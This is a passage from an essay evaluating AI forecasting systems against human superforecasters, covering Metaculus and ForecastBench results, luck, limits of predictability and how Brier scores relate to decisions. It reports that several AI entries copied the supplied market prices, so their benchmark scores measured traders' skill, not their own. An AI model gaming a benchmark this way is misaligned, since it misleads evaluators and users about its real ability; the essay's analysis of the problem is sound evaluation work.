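### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems compete individually. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. The summer Cup ended on 5 September with the first win by an AI. AI systems took first, second and fifth places among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

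The result is weak evidence that the winner forecasts better than the best people. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that a Cup has about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part in any such contest. With so few questions, a handful of surprising outcomes can reorder the leaders, and with hundreds of entrants, someone is likely to have been lucky as well as skilled. The standings changed late in the summer Cup. A leaderboard from 20 August, reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), had AI systems in first, fourth and fifth place and people in second and third. Sixteen days later, an AI system was in second place.

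The Cup's results support the more modest conclusion that AI systems now compete with strong human forecasters. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not yet compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close.

### Elections, conflicts, markets and longer horizons

An AI forecaster could score well overall and still be seriously weak on the questions that matter most to strategy. ForecastBench splits its scores between market and dataset questions, and Metaculus's spring analysis splits them by question format, so neither gives a separate result for elections.

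Metaculus could not learn much by sorting its 99 shared questions by topic. They came from a tournament that covered 17 subject categories, from elections to cryptocurrencies, so an even split would have put about six in each. With the variation seen in the spring, six questions would give a 95% interval of roughly 19 points either side of the average, which is about as much as the bot team's score has improved since Q2 2025.

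The available evidence on forecasting conflicts mostly comes from questions about the number of events. AI systems have overtaken superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions, but many of these come from ACLED, a database of conflict events, and a program could answer them well from past figures alone. Such figures may barely reflect the decisions that determine whether two governments will agree to a ceasefire, and ForecastBench groups questions of that kind with all the others in its market category.

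According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from an AI system, market prices and superforecasters, in a backtest starting in November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 cut, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%.

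That example shows less than the company suggests. When the Federal Reserve cuts rates, a 92% forecast of a cut gets a Brier score of 0.0064 and a 100% forecast gets zero. If the Federal Reserve had held rates, the 100% forecast would have scored 1, the worst possible. Only a long run of decisions could show whether the extra confidence was justified, and the Federal Reserve normally makes eight a year.

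There is even less evidence on longer horizons. A new system joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission, when only its one-week and one-month dataset forecasts have come due. The spring Metaculus questions all resolved between January and May. A study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, as described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. An AI system that matches superforecasters at 30 days might fall behind them at 300, and the 2026 leaderboards do not yet contain the data to rule this out.

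AI systems also seem to be worse at conditional forecasts, which the government in the sanctions case needs most. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written late in 2026 after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute was preparing a better test. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

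### What scaffolding adds

The top entries in these tests are systems built around one or more language models. The surrounding software, or scaffolding, searches for information, divides the work among copies of a model (sometimes called subagents) and combines their answers. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning to produce the final probability.

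ForecastBench has two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard ranks models without tools or extra training, while the tournament leaderboard lets developers add anything they like. The claim that AI matches the best human forecasters comes from the tournament leaderboard, so it applies to Cassi's system and is weak evidence of how well the models inside it would forecast alone.

Metaculus's own bots help show what scaffolding contributes. Each generally runs a search, gives one model a fixed prompt of about 30 lines, and combines five forecasts. The best of these simple bots came 2nd of 96 in Q2 2025, 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concludes that developers' scaffolding is improving, and wrote after the autumn round that scaffolding choices matter much more once everyone uses leading models.

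The falling rank probably overstates the effect, because outside developers could switch to newer models during a season while Metaculus's bots stayed the same. In the spring, nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4, while the best simple bot ran GPT-5.1. Using GPT-5.4 correlated more strongly with performance than any other feature in the survey, at 0.42, but none of the 33 features had a statistically significant link with the scores after Metaculus corrected for the number of comparisons.

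Combining forecasts has a clearer benefit. Against the Pros in the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But adding more, weaker bots lowered the team's score. In the summer, the ten-bot team scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The value of search is harder to establish. Alur and colleagues, who built the AIA Forecaster, call it arguably the most critical component of effective forecasting. Metaculus tested eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but had different search tools, or none. The bots with the best search tools scored slightly above the rest, but the bot with no search was not clearly worse than the one using Metaculus's usual news service. The confidence intervals were wide, so the test could have missed a useful effect. Some developers look for information that rivals lack. The Hindustan Times reports that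 the British startup Mantic gives its system paywalled datasets, and that Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their track records.

The same model can score quite differently depending on how long it reasons. Metaculus ran GPT-5.1 at two settings with the same prompt and news service. The bot that reasoned longer averaged 11.3 points against Metaculus's other bots, and the standard one averaged 4.6. The longer-reasoning version also scored higher in the other seven pairs Metaculus tested.

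In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would pass its Pro Forecasters by mid-2027, but it based this on results from models with a standard prompt. Teams of scaffolded bots came close to the Pros within months. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, anyone with access to such a model could soon get forecasts as accurate as those of Cassi's July system without building scaffolding.

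## Copied prices, luck and the limits of predictability

A system can score well on future events without being a skilled forecaster, even if nothing has leaked. It may have copied someone else's probabilities or been lucky. Some events are also so uncertain that strong and weak forecasters get similar scores. The second premise, that scores on future events reflect skill, holds only if testers can separate skill from these other influences.

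### Prices supplied with the questions

On a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might sell for 36 cents, which implies a 36% chance of the event. ForecastBench gives tournament entrants the market price with every market question, or the crowd's forecast if the question comes from a site without trading, such as Metaculus. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this figure is usually ten days old by the time entrants' forecasts are due.

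In 2025 the institute found that several models were copying the market prices they were given, so their scores on those questions mostly measured the traders' skill. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was then the highest-ranked model, ahead of several newer ones on market questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the supplied prices. It matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the market was half a percentage point.

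In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) later compared the market price with every entry that had at least 50 resolved market questions as of 11 August. Of these 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests.

The correction matters because, in so many tests, some entries will seem to beat the price by luck. Without it, the system Cassi submitted in May and the median superforecaster both seemed to beat the price. Dominus estimates that about 90 entries could plausibly be exactly as accurate as the market. If all 90 were, about two would look significantly better by chance alone.

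Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system deserve separate treatment because other people had already singled them out in July's dispute over parity. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.1003. The argument is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute drew attention to because it ranked first. Good luck on those questions could explain both the attention and the test result.

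The institute's published method supports the main step in this analysis. It measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own Brier score, so a forecaster as accurate as the market gets an adjusted score of zero. But Dominus's reading of the benchmark's code shows that the market price used here comes from the day forecasts are due, about ten days after the price that entrants receive. On 3,175 questions, the newer prices had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older ones 0.0843. An entry that copied the supplied price would therefore score about 0.008 worse than zero on average, and could be one of the 442. The test therefore does not show, as Dominus writes, that all 442 did worse than the price they were given.

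The result is milder when entries are compared with the supplied price itself. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries (75%) scored no better than submitting that price unchanged would have. The table shows Dominus's figures on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
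| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A program copying the supplied price | 70.9 |
| A program copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

When ForecastBench's own models weren't given the market price, they did little better than guessing. They did far better with it, but would have done better still by submitting the price unchanged. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right", but as a group they seem to have improved on it. Cassi scored too high to have only copied the price, unless it was also lucky.

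A close match with the market price does not prove copying. About half the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster will be close to the market. In July, Good Judgment complained that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently. Dominus found that one anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts, but outside developers do not publish what information their systems receive.

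The reanalysis also shows that the best AI score has risen more than the published figures suggest. Good Judgment gave the superforecasters' score on market questions as 80.3 in April. By August it had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and their accuracy relative to the market had not changed. The scale had shifted because the growing pool of questions had become harder for the markets. On the August scale, the AI system that scored 75.8 in April would have scored about 72. On that scale, the best AI score rose by nearly five points in four months, compared with 0.8 points in the published figures.

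*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) describes another way to test for skill beyond the market price. This unreviewed preprint comes from Vaticinus Research, whose authors develop forecasting systems. They predicted outcomes from the price alone, then added a model's forecasts and measured how much the predictions improved. A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still pass this test by noticing information traders have missed.

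Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, AI forecasts improved on the price alone by an average of about 0.001 on a logarithmic scale, and this improvement did not grow as developers released better models. For superforecasters, the improvement was about 0.09. If the price alone gave 60% to the outcome that occurred, an improvement of 0.09 would raise that to about 66%, and an improvement of 0.001 would raise it to 60.06%. The human figure comes from one round with 23 people and 56 questions. The AI figure mainly describes models that ForecastBench runs itself with standard prompts. Outside developers' systems, which had search and other tools, did slightly better, though the preprint treats this result as fragile.

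Withholding the price would help, but a system with web access can look it up. The institute expects capable models to find relevant markets on their own. Dominus recommends a simpler remedy: mark the score a copier would get on the leaderboard, so that readers can see how much each system added.

### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

The Financial Times test described earlier, in which an AI system matched the market on Federal Reserve decisions, shows the same problem outside ForecastBench. The system found the market price without being given it. According to Good Judgment, before the September 2025 meeting the system listed its starting points as Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which turns futures prices into probabilities. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

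The market is seldom far off on Fed rate decisions. Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, reported on a study that found such a record for Kalshi, a prediction market. A market can favor the right decision every time and still give it a probability of only 92%, so a better forecaster could score slightly higher. But a system that copies the market will get an excellent score.

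Superforecasters seem to have found some of that gain. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites a Financial Times analysis in which superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024–2025. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper's data journalist, Joel Suss, as writing that superforecasters had also beaten the market in 2023. Good Judgment chose what to quote, but the newspaper made the comparisons.

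Forecasts are a better test of judgment when the market is wrong. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards betting that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Federal Reserve had not signalled that it would stop, and they were right. A system that relied on market trackers would have moved with the market. But the company selected this example, and a test would need many like it to show which forecasters can tell when a price is wrong.

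### How many questions a close contest needs

Luck matters more as the gap between AI systems and people narrows. In Metaculus's spring 2026 round, where the bot team trailed the Pros by 1.25 points per question, the 95% interval extended 3.62 points on either side of that average. Such an interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. For the interval to exclude zero, the 3.62 would have to shrink to less than 1.25:

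questions needed = 99 × (3.62 ÷ 1.25)² ≈ 830

This assumes that the gap and the spread of scores across questions stay the same. To reach 830 questions, Metaculus would need more than eight tournaments with 99 shared questions each. That would take nearly three years at three tournaments a year, and developers would have replaced the bots long before then. Even with 830 questions, the chance of a significant result would be only about one in two, because the measured gap would often be below 1.25 by luck. A four-in-five chance would require about twice as many questions.

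A year earlier, in Q2 2025, the Pros led by 20.03 points, so about 20 questions with the same spread of scores would have been enough to rule out a lead of zero. The Metaculus tournaments could therefore show that people were clearly ahead in 2025, but they have too few questions to show who is slightly ahead now.

Luck also affects individual rankings, but doesn't fully explain them. Astral Codex Ten compared the spring Metaculus Cup with the standings partway through the summer one. Two people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, as were two AI systems. If 300 entrants had been ranked at random both times, fewer than one of the top ten would have reappeared on average.

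These calculations treat every question as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong if one event decides several of them. Suppose a war closes a major shipping route in the middle of a tournament and oil prices jump. Questions about petrol prices, inflation, airline shares and the next interest-rate decision may all depend on it. Forecasters would then gain or lose on all four depending on how likely they thought the war was, but the tournament would have tested them on only one event.

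A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. If n questions fall into equal groups of m, and scores within a group have correlation r, then

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the 99 questions came in groups of nine, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would count as about 20 independent questions (99 ÷ 5). The spring interval would then extend about 8 points either side of the average instead of 3.62. With a correlation of 1, the 99 questions would count as 11.

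Metaculus gives some related questions lower weights in the bot-only part of its tournament, but gives equal weight to all the questions that both bots and Pros answer. It picks these shared questions at random from each week's list, across many subjects, so large clusters of related questions are unlikely. They are more likely on ForecastBench, where one template can produce questions about many companies' share prices on the same day, and a fall in the stock market could decide most of them. Each dataset question also has up to eight dates, so a single trend can settle several forecasts. Market questions can be related too, but Dominus's test resamples them one at a time as if they were independent, so its intervals for Cassi and the superforecasters are probably too narrow.

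### How much is predictable at all

No forecaster could get a perfect score, even with unlimited questions. If an event has a 70% chance given everything anyone could find out beforehand, the best possible forecast is 70%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Of that 0.22, 0.21 is irreducible error and only 0.01 is due to lack of skill.

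In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that human forecasters are already close to this limit. They wrote that machines far outplay people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, which few real-world tasks do. They predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

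The 2026 results so far fit this prediction but don't test it well. The best AI systems have roughly matched top human forecasters, which would happen whether AI were reaching a ceiling or passing through the human level as it improved. Neither public test reports separate results for elections. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their prediction needs to be more precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If an AI system outperformed people only because its probabilities were better calibrated, they could reasonably say that the difference was not meaningful.

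Daniel Reeves has made a similar case from evidence about sport and film. He coauthored a 2010 study that compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The model for American football used only home advantage and the teams' win-loss records. The model for film revenues used the number of screens and the volume of web searches for the film. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the model's for football and 6% smaller for film. If people with money at stake can barely improve on such crude models, most of the remaining error may be chance.

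Scott Alexander's reply, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), pointed out that knowing the teams' records reduced the error only slightly compared with knowing just which team was at home. The market's further gain was half as large. So a 3% gain may represent a lot of skill in a field where even the most obvious information helps little.

Football is such a field partly because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since fewer people would watch a predictable sport. Reeves and his coauthors anticipated this objection in the 2010 study and recalculated the errors for games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37% of the data. The two betting markets had errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points, and the simple model had 13.5, so the markets' advantage remained small even in uneven games.

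Alexander was not persuaded, because geopolitical questions look much more predictable than football. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score from always answering 50%. On Metaculus, the Pro Forecasters' score is about 0.13 better. Part of that larger gain requires no insight into events, because 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved No. A program that always answered 33% would have beaten one that always answered 50% by about 0.03. Subtracting this still leaves a gain of 0.10, more than twice the gain in sport.

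This shows that people can predict a good deal about world affairs, but not how much more an AI could predict. Alexander made three rough guesses at that. In the most cautious, AI improves on the best people by as much as the markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study. In the boldest, it improves on them by as much as chess programs have improved on human champions. He then imagined a market run by skilled forecasters that stood at 50% on an event that would happen. On average, the AI would give the event 54% under the most cautious guess and 62% under the boldest.

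Even 54% would be a larger advance than it appears. A well-calibrated forecaster could reach that average by assigning 64% on half of such questions and 36% on the other half, since 0.64² + 0.36² is about 0.54. Its Brier score would be 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the market. That 0.02 improvement is about as large as the lead superforecasters had over GPT-4.5 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results.

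Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters. He warns that his calculations are rough and depend partly on figures from AI systems. He also had an AI coding tool repeat the sports comparison with recent bets on Polymarket and Kalshi. The result was almost the same as in 2010, despite the enormous growth of these markets, but he could not follow the tool's reasoning and does not vouch for the result.

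The limit also depends on the question and on what information is available. Alexander suggests that someone who understood AI and economics deeply enough could answer almost with certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, while today's experts disagree widely. Prices on ForecastBench became more accurate in the ten days before forecasts were due, presumably because news arrived. Ministers who know their government's private deliberations can be nearly certain of its next decision when everyone else would consider it about 50% likely. An AI system with better sources could therefore outperform people who already make the best possible use of public information.

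### What a plateau would mean

In July, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was a test case for AI in general. If AI reaches the level of top human forecasters and then stops improving, he wrote, there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

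A plateau in forecasting scores would be weaker evidence than it might seem, because it could have several causes. AI systems might have stopped getting better at forecasting. They might be copying market prices so closely that their scores could rise only when the markets became more accurate. Or they might have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case a more capable system would score no higher. Chess has no comparable limit near the human level, so the superiority of chess programs could still be measured after they passed the world champion.

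Combining forecasts can help distinguish these causes. If adding another group's forecasts to an AI's makes the combination more accurate, the AI had missed some information, and its plateau was below the limit of predictability. The Vaticinus preprint suggests that market prices were below that limit in 2024, since combining them with superforecasters' forecasts improved accuracy. If forecasts from several independent groups didn't improve on the AI's, the limit would become a more plausible explanation, though the groups and the AI might all have missed the same information.

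Forecasters who reached the limit of predictability could still differ as strategists. Suppose two poker players each need one more heart to complete a flush, with nine hearts among the 47 cards they have not seen. Both know that the chance on the next card is 9 in 47, or about 19%, and skill cannot improve that forecast. One of them may still win far more money over a year by choosing better when to bet or fold.

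The same could happen in the sanctions case. Two advisers might give the same chance that sanctions will work, and that might be the best forecast anyone could make. But one of them might also think of a private offer that is more likely to succeed. Both would get the same score on a forecasting test that covered only sanctions.

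## From a probability to a decision

The fourth premise, that anticipation largely determines good choice, is easiest to defend when nobody opposes the decision-maker. For example, when a fruit grower decides each evening whether to heat an orchard against frost, the weather does not respond to the decision. In such problems, better Brier scores lead to better decisions on average, and a short calculation shows by how much. But this average covers decision-makers with very different costs, so it may not hold for a particular one.

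### What accuracy saves

Suppose a frost costs the grower 1 unit, the value of the crop, if the crop is unprotected. Heating costs c units, where c is between 0 and 1, and always saves the crop. If the chance of frost is p, the grower pays c by heating or loses p on average by not heating, so heating is better when p is greater than c. A grower whose heating costs a fifth of the crop's value should heat whenever the chance of frost is above 20%. This is the cost-loss model, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces to work by Angstrom in 1922.

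A grower with perfect foresight would pay c to heat on frosty nights and nothing on others. Regret is whatever a real grower loses beyond that. A grower who relies on a forecast f heats only when f is above c. If frost comes and f was no higher than c, the grower loses 1 instead of c, so the regret is 1 − c. If no frost comes and f was above c, the grower paid for heating that wasn't needed, so the regret is c.

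Growers differ in their costs. To average over them, give every value of c from 0 to 1 equal weight. If frost comes, only growers whose c is at least f have any regret, and the average is

∫ from f to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − f)² ÷ 2

If no frost comes, only growers whose c is below f have any regret, and the average is

∫ from 0 to f of c dc = f² ÷ 2

Since (1 − f)² and f² are the Brier scores in the two cases, average regret is exactly half the Brier score.

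The result is a special case of a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish. His paper *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) gave a method of comparing forecasters that covers both proper scoring rules and simple decisions between two actions. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein explains in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) that choosing a proper scoring rule amounts to choosing how much weight to give decisions at each value of c. The Brier score weights them all equally. The logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, weights them by 1 ÷ (c(1 − c)), so a decision with a probability threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 50%.

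The formula also converts a difference in Brier scores into money. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.006 better than GPT-5 Mini's in the FutureSearch test, and half of that is 0.003. If every decision put $1 million at risk and all values of c were equally common, using GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 Mini would save $3,000 per decision.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Suppose cloudy and clear nights are equally common, with a 10% chance of frost on cloudy nights and 60% on clear ones. Two forecasters each make one error of 15 percentage points.

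| | Cloudy nights | Clear nights |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of frost | 10% | 60% |
| Forecaster A | 25% | 60% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 45% |

A and B both have an expected Brier score of about 0.176, so scoring them on more nights would not reliably separate them on a leaderboard. But growers who rely on them will make different mistakes. A grower who trusts A and whose heating costs 0.2 will heat on cloudy nights, paying 0.2 to avoid an average loss of 0.1. A grower who trusts B and whose heating costs 0.5 will leave the orchard unheated on clear nights, saving 0.5 but losing 0.6 on average.

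| Cost of heating | Average cost per night using the true chances | Using A | Using B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

A forecaster with a worse score can even be the better adviser. Suppose C says 10% on cloudy nights and only 30% on clear ones. C's expected Brier score is 0.21, much worse than A's. But the grower who can heat for 0.2 would make the right decision every night by following C, because C's forecast is above 20% on clear nights and below it on cloudy ones.

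Doctors face the same difficulty. According to Flores and colleagues, medical critics of the Brier score object that it averages over thresholds no clinician would use. A doctor deciding on a lymph-node biopsy might use a risk threshold between 5% and 20%, so how well a model separates a 60% risk from an 80% risk hardly matters. Flores and colleagues propose averaging regret only over the plausible range of thresholds. This works if the tester knows who will use the forecasts. A public benchmark has many users, and Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, shows that a score built on one average set of thresholds does not necessarily protect the user it suits worst. Sharma derives a weighting with a better worst-case guarantee, but models trained with it in two synthetic experiments did not consistently perform better.

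The way a system combines its forecasts can change one user's decision but not another's. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, consider two sources that give probabilities of 30% and 80%. Averaging gives 55%. Multiplying the odds, which is correct if the sources have independent evidence and started from even odds, gives 63%. A grower with a threshold of 50% would heat either way, but one with a threshold of 60% would heat only if the odds were multiplied.

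### Payoffs, options and questions

So far the grower has known c, but in most important decisions somebody has to work it out. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide decision-making into prediction and judgment, where judgment means working out what each action would be worth in each situation. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can kill and unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Patients disagree about how to weigh these harms, and a more accurate cancer forecast does not settle that disagreement. Likewise, the government in the sanctions case cannot learn from a forecast how much lost trade the withdrawal of troops is worth.

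When a loss is rare and very large, a forecasting error can lead to an expensive decision but barely change the Brier score. Suppose a dam has a 3% chance of failing this year. Failure would cost $1 billion, and emergency work that would prevent it costs $20 million, so c is 0.02. A forecast of 1% would lead the owner to skip the work, saving $20 million but accepting an expected loss of $30 million. Forecasting 1% instead of 3% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. A tester would need about 1,100 independent questions like this one to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 3%.

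Levinstein discusses fire insurance in similar terms. An owner who thinks the house has a 1% chance of burning down will pay a good deal for a policy, and one who thinks the chance is 0.01% will not. The logarithmic score suits this range better than the Brier score. The logarithmic score is less suited to much smaller probabilities, because the owner will act the same way whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million.

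Yes-or-no forecasts also leave out how much people stand to lose, as Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock have pointed out. A question about whether a war will kill more than 1,000 people resolves Yes whether 1,001 people die or a million do. A forecaster could score perfectly on hundreds of such questions without knowing which wars would be catastrophic.

A probability also does not supply new options. Suppose the chance of frost is 25% and heating costs 0.3. The grower should not heat and will lose 0.25 on average. Then somebody suggests covering half the trees for 0.1, which lowers the average cost to 0.225 (0.1 for the covers plus 0.125 in expected frost damage). This saves 0.025 a night with the same forecast, about eight times the average saving from replacing GPT-5 Mini with GPT-5.

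Choosing what to forecast is also a skill. Suppose the chance of frost is 30% and heating costs 0.4, so the grower is not planning to heat. There is a 40% chance that the wind will drop by midnight, which would raise the chance of frost to 60%; otherwise it falls to 10%. Knowing in advance whether the wind will drop would cut the average cost from 0.30 to 0.22, because the grower would heat only on still nights. Now suppose a humidity reading would move the chance of frost to either 38% or 22%. Neither figure is above 40%, so the grower would not heat in either case. A perfect forecast of humidity would therefore be worth nothing here, though it would earn as good a Brier score as a perfect forecast of wind. ForecastBench cannot test this skill, as Good Judgment objected, because it supplies the questions.

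### Forecasting the results of one's own actions

The link between the Brier score and good decisions depends on the assumption that the action has no effect on whether the event happens. This assumption suits decisions such as preparing for frost or carrying an umbrella. Levinstein considers only actions of this kind, and he notes that your confidence in getting a promotion differs from your confidence in getting it if you bribe your boss. Sanctions are like the bribe because the government would impose them to change what happens.

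Conditional forecasts of how likely war is if the government imposes sanctions, and how likely it is otherwise, can be accurate and still point to the wrong choice. The table gives invented figures for 200 disputes, half of them tense and half calm.

| Type of dispute | Sanctions | No sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 32 wars in 80 disputes (40%) | 10 wars in 20 disputes (50%) |
| Calm | 1 war in 20 disputes (5%) | 8 wars in 80 disputes (10%) |
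| All | 33 wars in 100 disputes (33%) | 18 wars in 100 disputes (18%) |

If disputes of the same type are otherwise alike, sanctions make war less likely in both types. Yet wars are nearly twice as common in disputes with sanctions, because governments mostly impose them in tense disputes, where war is already likelier (an example of confounding). A forecaster who cannot tell which disputes are tense should predict a 33% chance of war with sanctions and 18% without, and would earn the best expected Brier score possible with that information. But a government that mistook this difference for the effect of sanctions would stop imposing them. These 200 disputes led to 51 wars; there would have been about 60 without any sanctions and about 45 with sanctions in every dispute.

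The problem has drawn most attention in debates about futarchy, a form of government invented by the economist Robin Hanson. Traders bet on how well things would go under each policy, and the government adopts the policy with the better price. In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that such markets share the problems of observational studies. An older post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, uses an imaginary US presidential election to show how confounding can lead a futarchy to the wrong decision.

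Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, acknowledges the problem but treats it as manageable. How serious it is depends on how much the decision reveals to forecasters. If they know everything the government knows, including whether the dispute is tense, they will answer 40% and 50%, and the comparison will be sound. But if ministers have secret reports that an attack is coming, a good forecaster will treat their decision to impose sanctions as a sign of danger and raise the probability of war.

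Forecasters, including AI systems, could instead estimate the effect of sanctions, but their estimates would be hard to score. If the government imposes sanctions, nobody finds out what would have happened without them. Conditional betting markets handle this by cancelling trades when the condition is not met. In an example from *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a trader who pays 12 cents for a conditional contract then gets the 12 cents back. Even excellent scores on conditional questions would therefore cover only forecasts about actions that somebody took.

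Cancellation can also reward dishonesty. Suppose an adviser earns money by improving the current forecasts, which give a narrow embargo a 50% chance of success and a private offer 80%. Only the adviser knows that the embargo's real chance is 70%. If the adviser reports this, the government still makes the offer, the embargo question never resolves, and the adviser earns nothing. The adviser does better by reporting 70% for the embargo and a false 60% for the offer. The government then chooses the embargo, with its 70% chance of success, over the offer, with its 80% chance. The adviser earns money for the accurate embargo forecast and loses none for the false one, because nobody makes the offer.

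*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that no scoring rule reliably prevents this if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. The remedy is to decide partly at random, so that any option could be chosen. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes such a scheme for bets on whether scientific findings would hold up if the studies were repeated. Each study might have a 5% chance of being repeated, and bets on the selected studies would pay 20 times as much to make up for bets on the rest, which pay nothing. Random selection also removes confounding, because the result of a lottery doesn't depend on the situation. A government could hardly use a lottery to decide on sanctions, even one that heavily favoured the option that looked best.

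### Predicting randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to treatments by lottery. The comparison group approximates what would have happened without the treatment, so researchers can answer a question about the effect of an action. Several studies have used such experiments to test forecasters.

People forecast fairly well as a group. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope compared forecasts from 208 academic experts with the results of a 15-treatment experiment on online workers. The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. Individual experts were much less reliable, and 96% of forecasters did worse than the average forecast.

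*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers a wider range of research, with 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Again the average forecast was informative, but forecasters overestimated the effects. Expertise in the field did not make them more accurate, and those who were more confident tended to be less accurate. If every forecast is double the true effect, a funder with limited money can still use the forecasts to rank programmes, but will approve too many if it funds every programme whose forecast benefit exceeds its cost.

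Language models reached a similar standard some time ago, at least on surveys. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) used GPT-4 to simulate the answers of representative Americans in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. Later results from the project showed that the model, like people, overestimated effect sizes. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found correlations of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for a group of 119 experts, but only in a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions.

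The most demanding test so far uses economic experiments with results from 2026. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies. Without web access, the models had to predict the size of each effect. For example, they predicted how much a set of pricing offers would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and each model received questions only from papers that appeared after its training cutoff.

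GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or less than one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15. The table gives average squared errors for those papers, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
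| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
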